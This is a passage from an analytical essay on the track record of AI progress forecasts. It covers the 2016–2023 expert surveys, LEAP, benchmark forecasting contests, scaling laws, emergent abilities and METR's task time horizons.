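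The test of speed is fairly convincing for tasks that were forecast to arrive within about five years. The test of order is weaker, because Levermore shuffled the dates only once and got an unlucky draw. With his revised verdicts and his rounding, the average score over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts' real order. With his original verdicts, only about one in 36 does. The difference comes from two verdicts he reversed. He had first judged that AI had mastered the video game StarCraft 2 and that it could not explain its moves in games. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks the same 30% chance, and so expressed no view about their order, would have scored 0.215, almost exactly the experts' revised score.

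Levermore acknowledges that his rounding caused some of the errors, because it treats a task expected in six years and a task expected in fifty as equally unlikely. But the errors also varied by type of task. About 70% of the experts' total penalty came from six tasks that were given only a 10% chance but that AI did. Five of the six involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, and explaining moves in games. Four tasks given a 50% chance did not happen, of which three were video games and the fourth was laundry. Levermore also wrote that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding and slower in game playing and robotics. So even forecasts with the right overall pace were partly wrong about the order of milestones.

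### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes almost identical questions, put to authors from the same two conferences, and 738 responses. (Another team had run a survey in 2019, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports, but it had reworded many of the questions, so AI Impacts advised against comparing most of the answers directly.)

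The writer Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts in a June 2023 article for Asterisk. By his grading, the 2016 respondents had predicted six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did much worse, with nine tasks arriving before their median date and none on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% interval, so they had thought such early dates very unlikely.

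The finding that nine tasks came early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024, so in June 2023 no task could yet be late, and anything AI had already done counted as early. The eight tasks outside the interval are stronger evidence, as is the fact that AI had done some of them before the survey began. Respondents in 2022 thought AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, including a World Series champion. They gave 2025 for sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and for writing simple Python programs, both of which Alexander dates to 2021.

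Respondents may have assumed that a task on the list couldn't have been done yet and reinterpreted it as something harder. Alexander looked for tasks where this could not have happened and found five that ChatGPT was the first AI to do, less than four months after the survey closed. Respondents had predicted that these were four to ten years away, similar to their predictions for the other hard problems on the list.

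Alexander also checked the order of the milestones by comparing how soon the 2022 respondents expected AI to do each task with how soon it did. The correlation was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They expected Angry Birds first, but by his grading no AI had done it.

Levermore and Alexander disagree in large part because they graded different answers. Alexander was as impressed by the 2016 dates as Levermore was. The puzzle is why similar researchers did so much worse when they answered the same questions with six more years of evidence.

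Alexander suggests that many respondents gave a stock answer instead of estimating a date. "About five years" or "about ten years" is a respectable answer in any year for a problem that sounds hard but not hopeless. A stock answer of six or seven years would have been close to ChatGPT's release if given in 2016, but off by six or seven years if given in 2022.

The 2016 answers fit this fairly well. For 15 of the 32 tasks in Levermore's table, the median answer for a 50% chance is exactly ten years, and for 13 of those, the median for a 10% chance is exactly five years. The group includes transcribing speech, assembling Lego and outrunning the best human athletes. Careful estimates for such different problems would be unlikely to agree so closely.

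Alexander found that the date for the median task moved three years later between the surveys. It would have moved six years later if respondents had only given stock answers about how many years away a task was, and not at all if they had given well-informed estimates and learned nothing new. Some dates moved much earlier. Respondents moved publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, the Putnam competition (a very difficult mathematics contest for university students) from 2051 to 2027, and a best-selling novel from 2046 to 2032. So they had noticed signs of faster progress in mathematics and writing before ChatGPT came out.

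### One program, five milestones

Alexander credits a single general-purpose chatbot, ChatGPT, with five of the tasks: sorting long lists of numbers, answering simple factual questions, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no agreed answer, and explaining moves in computer games. The questionnaire presented these as separate problems, and its description of the sorting task included notes on several experimental neural networks that other researchers had designed to learn such procedures.

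Anyone who had expected five separate inventions made a form error, like the one in world C, but we can't tell from the answers who did. Each respondent dated a handful of tasks one at a time and had nowhere to write that the same program would do several of them. Someone who foresaw a single general system would have given the tasks similar dates, but so would someone who expected five unrelated programs in the same year. In 2022 the median dates for the five tasks were spread over more than five years, which suggests that most respondents were not thinking of one system, though nobody asked them whether they were.

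The grouping also affects how we should interpret the nine tasks that AI achieved early. If one program accounted for five of them, treating each task as separate evidence that the respondents expected progress to be too slow counts one surprise five times. The respondents may have been wrong about one thing, the general usefulness of large language models, rather than separately wrong about sorting, answering questions and explaining games.

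### Tasks or occupations?

The survey's most famous question was when machines would be able to do everything better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked one group about *tasks*, and the group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2061. They asked a smaller group about *occupations*, and that group's forecast reached 50% in 2138.

The researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation 77 years after they could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two milestones should arrive together. A gap appeared again each time the team repeated the survey.

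| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible reasons why the occupations and tasks groups answered differently, but don't claim to know which is right. The occupations group first had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of obstacles. People may also think of an occupation as including physical work, or may picture employers actually replacing their staff, although the question told them to ignore that. Only the tasks group was told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

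Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, respondents who gave years put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In 2016, respondents who gave years thought AI had a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song within ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the chance at 27.5%.

This makes it hard to say how wrong the researchers were about speed. If machines can do everything by 2060, the 2016 group asked about tasks will have been almost exactly right, and the group asked about occupations will have been 78 years too late. Yet both groups came from the same conferences and differed mainly in which question they happened to get. A change between two surveys with the same wording is better evidence, because any bias from the wording should be about the same in both.

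### After ChatGPT

The next survey took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed what the public thought AI could do. The team widened the survey to six publications and conferences, offered $50 for taking part, and got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those they contacted. The date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

Forecasts for narrow tasks hardly changed. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 got earlier dates and 11 got later ones, with an average shift of one year earlier. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 answers, and found that researchers now gave later dates for 15 of them. Over those seven years, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, while the dates for most of the steps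 towards it moved later. Respondents may have changed the date for human-level AI, a broad and vague milestone, because of the news and given the usual five or ten years for everything else. That would explain the pattern better than a considered revision of the timetable.

The occupations group was also asked to name a job that would be among the last for machines to take over, which gives some idea of the order the researchers expected. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, ahead of scientists with 77 and medical staff with 56. Respondents may have had good reasons for these choices, or they may have found it easiest to see the difficulties in work they knew.

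In the 2023 questionnaire, Grace and her colleagues also listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 81% that they would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Another question in the list concerned surprising behavior, and 69% expected the systems to show it often. Later researchers could use these predictions to check whether respondents were wrong about what AI would be like. However, predictions about "at least some" systems twenty years away are hard to get wrong.

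Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios about AI's effects deserved, and 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers cannot be graded as forecasts, because a high rating could mean that a respondent thought a scenario was likely or only that it would be terrible. Respondents could also add a worry of their own, in case the organisers had missed something, but only 115 of 1,345 did.

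The 2023 survey still seems to be the latest in the series with published results. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in reply to a question on a discussion forum (AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*).

### Asking the same people again

Each of these surveys reached mostly new people. Only about 45 of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so a change in the average could mean that researchers had changed their minds or that different researchers had replied. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting methods, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to follow one group over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, the general public and experts, who include economists as well as computer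 scientists. The second round included a question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, while the largest group, 97 people, worked at policy think tanks.

The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters again rated how important AI would be by 2040, nine months after they first did so. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since the same people answered both times, some must have changed their minds. But the scale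 measures only the size of AI's effects, so a panellist who expects AI to cure diseases and one who expects it to destroy democracy can both answer 9.

Panellists also estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a commercial system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was also 2047, but for machines that do every task, including physical work, more cheaply than people. The LEAP experts gave a later date for what looks like an easier target, after two and a half more years of rapid progress. But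 they were a different mix of people answering a different question, and given the 77-year gap in the 2016 survey, it would be unwise to read much into a three-year difference.

One of the short-term questions was about METR's measure of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below a given level. When the round opened, the best model could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected most of that progress to take the rest of the year, so they clearly underestimated its speed.

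LEAP also asked panellists whether a scenario of slow, moderate or rapid progress would best fit the year 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (*A major flaw*) objects that there were only these three options. Because the scenarios ranged from slow to fast, a panellist who expected great progress in mathematics and almost none in robotics would have had to choose an overall speed, even though their opinion was about the order of advances.

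### Eight of the 2016 tasks in late 2026

The first survey is now ten years old, so we can see errors that nobody could have found in 2023. This table shows the 2016 median forecasts, with both wordings combined.

| Task | 2016 forecast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Not shown at that speed |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown |
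| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | Done in 2021 |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | Done in 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Close, but disputable |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km on a two-legged robot | 2028 | Robots have the pace |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | Largely done |

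Several of these verdicts are debatable. Levermore marked the essay as not done in February 2023. He had ChatGPT write a history essay, and a friend who teaches the subject gave it 5 out of 9, a good pass but not a high grade. He later said that GPT-4, which came out in March, probably met the standard. For StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 but didn't show that it could reliably beat the very best. A laboratory might well be able to build a system that does so now if it tried, in which case the task has been feasible for some time and the table's verdict is too harsh.

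The song is a similar case. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads, but a song can do that with a few thousand sales. As for the race, the organisers of Beijing's half-marathon reported in April 2026 that a robot made by the phone company Honor had finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, well under the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 km in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance.

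The results in mathematics are clearer. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human score was 90. AI has since proved famous theorems too, but the 2016 task requires AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, routinely and without help. In 2023 respondents still expected this to take 22 years, and expected solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27.

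The 2016 forecasts were too late for some tasks and too early for others, so multiplying them all by the same factor would not correct them. Respondents expected AI to take 34 years to match the best Putnam entrants, but it took about nine and a half, less than a third of the forecast. They expected laundry to take under six years, but it has taken more than ten, almost twice the forecast. Of the 32 tasks, they had placed theorems last, the Putnam second to last, and laundry among the first few.

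Levermore's scoring could not have shown this in 2023. AI had not yet done either mathematical task, as the experts had predicted, so each task added only 0.01 to the total before he averaged it. Under the same rule today, each would add 0.81. The 2022 respondents, who did badly in Alexander's comparison, did better here. They gave 2027 for both the Putnam and laundry, which was two years too late for the Putnam.

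## Forecasts of benchmark scores and the trends behind them

Most of the dates forecast in Grace's surveys were years or decades away. Benchmark forecasts can usually be checked within a year or two, which gives forecasters the quick feedback that, according to Armstrong and Sotala, helps experts do well. If practice reduces errors about how fast AI moves, these forecasts are a good place to look for that improvement.

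### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters on a platform called Hypermind. They had to predict the best score any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, the set of contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and still classify pictures altered slightly to fool them.

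| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters had expected AI to reach 52% on MATH in 2025, but it nearly reached that score in 2022. Shifting every forecast to an earlier date would have made the MATH and MMLU forecasts more accurate but the forecast for altered pictures less accurate, since progress there was slower than expected.

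The error on MATH would have been much smaller a day earlier. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June itself. Until then the record had been about 7%, slightly below the forecast. A score that moves in jumps is a poor measure of speed when checked once a year, but the forecasters had plainly thought a jump of that size almost impossible.

The Hypermind forecasters may not have been trying very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. Steinhardt therefore paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, who worked without that limit. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026.

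In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The best scores turned out to be 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both close to the middle of his forecast range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two published advances should already be enough to reach about 74%.

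*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from these results that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year and superforecasters had not. The evidence for this is thin. In the first year, Steinhardt based his low opinion of researchers' forecasts on his own expectations and hallway conversations. In the second year, he judged different researchers, who had given probabilities in a tournament. The tournament had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, so he also had to guess how its forecasts would turn out. Steinhardt is the only researcher we can follow through both years, and he did improve.

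He had also explained how he expected the scores to rise. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and thought they could easily add 14 points. The score rose by 19. He later attributed about 11 points of the gain to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data, and about 8 to extra training on step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten that a new model would have more data, and had expected the benefit of step-by-step work to come from better prompts rather than from training. For MMLU, he had predicted that general progress in language models would matter more than anything designed for the exam, and GPT-4 set the record without special preparation. So he was right about most of the method as well as the number. Few benchmark forecasts can be checked for form errors, because few forecasters say how they expect scores to rise.

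### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The tournament in Steinhardt's comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The organisers asked 172 questions on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

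The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table shows the probability each group gave to the scores that AI later reached. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
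| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups gave even lower odds to the gold-medal score that AI reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

If these three results had been independent, the superforecasters would have given all three together about a one in 700 chance. But the same language models take all three tests, so the results were not independent. As with the five survey tasks that ChatGPT did, the superforecasters may have made one large mistake about language models rather than several.

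In their first forecasts of the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because they hadn't heard about Minerva. Some participants then read about Steinhardt's contest, and one wrote that it was a warning not to underestimate future progress. By October the superforecasters had raised their estimates considerably, but the estimates were still too low.

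But the same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Experts' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were too high by a factor of 60, and superforecasters' by a factor of 32. In each of these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. So their better record on AI may come partly from a general optimism about technology.

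Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. This result is not specific to AI, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. On MATH, however, a forecast of no change made in the autumn of 2022 would have been 19 points too low by the next summer. The medians of the participants' forecasts were much more accurate than the individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

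Experts were still underestimating benchmark scores three years later. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The median forecast for 2026 was therefore too low by only about three problems.

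### The AI Digest survey

A group of forecasters who expected much faster progress predicted benchmark scores more accurately. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the results.

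| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | about 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
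| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the performance of the program that the AI has to improve, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert.

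The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancelled out. The median forecast from people who answered before o3 came out was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. People who had seen o3's sudden jump adjusted in the right direction but slightly too far, as you would expect from forecasters who pay attention to news without knowing how typical it is.

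Some of the other errors came from guesses about companies rather than about technology. Several respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on Cybench, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. A benchmark forecast predicts the best published score, so it can be wrong because of what a company chooses to publish. The tests also change; OSWorld's organisers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

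The AI Digest respondents' good results may reflect who answered rather than any learning, so they are not good evidence that forecasters have improved. The respondents were mostly readers of the AI Digest's newsletter and followers of its account on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views would probably also have given higher forecasts in 2021 than Hypermind's traders did.

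The other half of the survey was about risks and effects. At the time, OpenAI rated its models' dangers in four areas. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise during 2025, 65% for the ability to act independently, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to prove much. Many respondents had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. They were probably right, but they underestimated the other way the rating could rise, which was for a model to give enough help to people with only basic training. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, in April 2025, so that forecast can't be scored.

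Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The forecasts were low partly because the starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. But even from the correct total of about $6.4 billion, the doubling or tripling that many respondents expected would have produced only $19.2 billion at most. Respondents overestimated public concern by a factor of three.

The results look more like errors about AI's effects than about its speed. AI became about as capable as the respondents had expected, but it earned more money and worried fewer people. The revenue error could be described as one of speed, because the companies earned the money sooner than expected. But correcting all the forecasts would have meant speeding up the one for revenue, slowing down the one for public concern, and leaving most of the benchmark forecasts roughly alone.

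Ajeya Cotra, who had written about experts' surprise in 2023, came third among the 421. She had years of forecasting practice and one of the best track records available. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the length of software tasks that AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and by 5 March she had publicly abandoned the forecast as far too low. The trends that forecasters extend help explain how this happened.

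### A smooth curve that doesn't name any abilities

The most reliable trend in AI is in how well language models predict text. A model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. If it gave the right one a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 1.39 for one quarter. The average error over a large amount of text is the model's *loss*. Companies measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

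In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a simple curve as developers use larger models, more text and more computing. If developers balance these well, loss is roughly proportional to *C* raised to the power −0.05, where *C* is the amount of computing, so ten times as much computing cuts loss by about 11%. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that the best balance used much more text than Kaplan's group had thought, but the curve remained smooth.

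These *scaling laws* let a company predict a large model's loss from small models' losses. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power.

But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it is a poor guide to any particular skill. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion adjustable numbers added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. No one could have predicted from the loss curve that a new skill was about to appear, or that it would be addition rather than, say, chess.

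A forecaster with a perfect scaling law could know how fast text prediction will improve and still be wrong about the order in which everything else happens.

### Twenty steps in a row

A simple model shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a program must get all of them right, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

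| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises gently, but the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Someone who tested the 70% program on 100 tasks would most likely record no successes and conclude that it couldn't do them. They would reach almost the same conclusion at 80%, but by 99% the program would seem to have acquired a new ability.

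In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They collected dozens of apparent examples. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. If this is a real feature of how models learn, extending trends will fail to predict abilities that no model has yet, which is where forecasters most need help.

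Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, as in the last column of the table. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic answers instead, larger versions of the model did gradually better. They also used larger sets of problems and found that small models occasionally got the whole answer right, which shorter tests had missed. In BIG-Bench, a widely used collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under two ways of marking, one of which required an exact match. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

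Wei's group had anticipated part of this objection. They had noticed that models were giving the right answers higher probabilities while their test scores were still at chance, and had warned that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress. They replied, in effect, that the all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A program that gets 18 of 20 steps right may be no use to someone who needs a working bridge design.

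Later work has partly supported both sides. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. On some tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then rose, even when they scored answers on a gradual scale. This suggests that some jumps aren't just products of the scoring method. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues found a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the particular wrong answers offered as well as to the right one. Charlie Snell and colleagues found a partial way to predict jumps. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when ordinary models would acquire it. This worked for models with up to about four times as much computing, a fairly small increase when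 each generation may use ten times as much as the last.

Smoother scores can therefore turn some surprises about what AI can do into questions about how fast it improves. But this works only if someone has already thought of the ability and written a test for it. Schaeffer could rescore GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit because researchers had already tested it on arithmetic. If a model improves gradually at something nobody is testing, its progress will look sudden.

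### Computing at the time of use

The scaling laws describe the computing that developers use to train a model. A model can also use more computing when it answers, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or trying the problem several times. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 made this a second way to improve results. GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when another program chose the best of 1,000 attempts. Its results also improved steadily as it spent more time reasoning.

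In the twenty-step example, a program that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing the task. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 92%. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one, which is easy for code that either passes its tests or doesn't and much harder for an essay.

After this, the same model could get different scores depending on how much computing it used. In December 2024 the organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within their normal budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Anyone who forecasts the "best score" on such a test therefore has to guess how much someone will be willing to spend on computing.

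The new variable also weakened the link between loss and ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Even a perfect extrapolation of loss from GPT-4o to o3 would therefore have predicted almost no progress. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which o3 learned to reason at length. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledges that although loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, it leaves out whatever the model then learns from reinforcement learning.

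Minerva's surprising score in 2022 had depended on the same idea. Google had the model answer each problem dozens of times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 33.6% with a single attempt to 50.3%. That July, Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement, and the largest was a better way of choosing among many answers. Researchers knew about the method, but it was missing from the trend lines because few people had expected it to become a main way to improve models.

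### How long a task can AI do?

METR's task-length measure avoids some of these problems because it depends on what a model achieves, not on how the developer achieved it. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled people to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It also has a model try each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% *time horizon*. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself needs.

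When METR published the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, or growing about threefold a year. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The paper forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Cotra used this trend. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extending the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by December. Because growth seemed to have quickened, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. A few weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the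 end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She had allowed for faster progress and still underestimated its speed, but she corrected her estimate within two months, raising it more than fourfold.

Measuring time horizons has become the main difficulty. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the long tasks at least some of the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, came out at 16 hours or more, with a range of 8.5 to 55. METR now warns that figures above 16 hours from that set of tasks are unreliable. The problem was foreseeable, since METR (2026) had admitted in January that even its newly enlarged set had few tasks that the latest models failed. In an informal poll, its staff put the chance of having no comparable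 figure for the end of the year at about 40%.

Cotra also doubts that the measure would make sense for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one fault, but a project that takes a person a year usually consists of many smaller jobs. If AI agents can do each of those jobs and keep good enough notes, they might finish the whole project without being able to do a "one-year task". For tasks past a certain length, the horizon may depend less on how hard the work is than on how well someone can divide it up.

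There are problems with short tasks too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a straight-line trend would count both as equal progress because each is a tenfold increase. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for uncertainty about how long tasks take people could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

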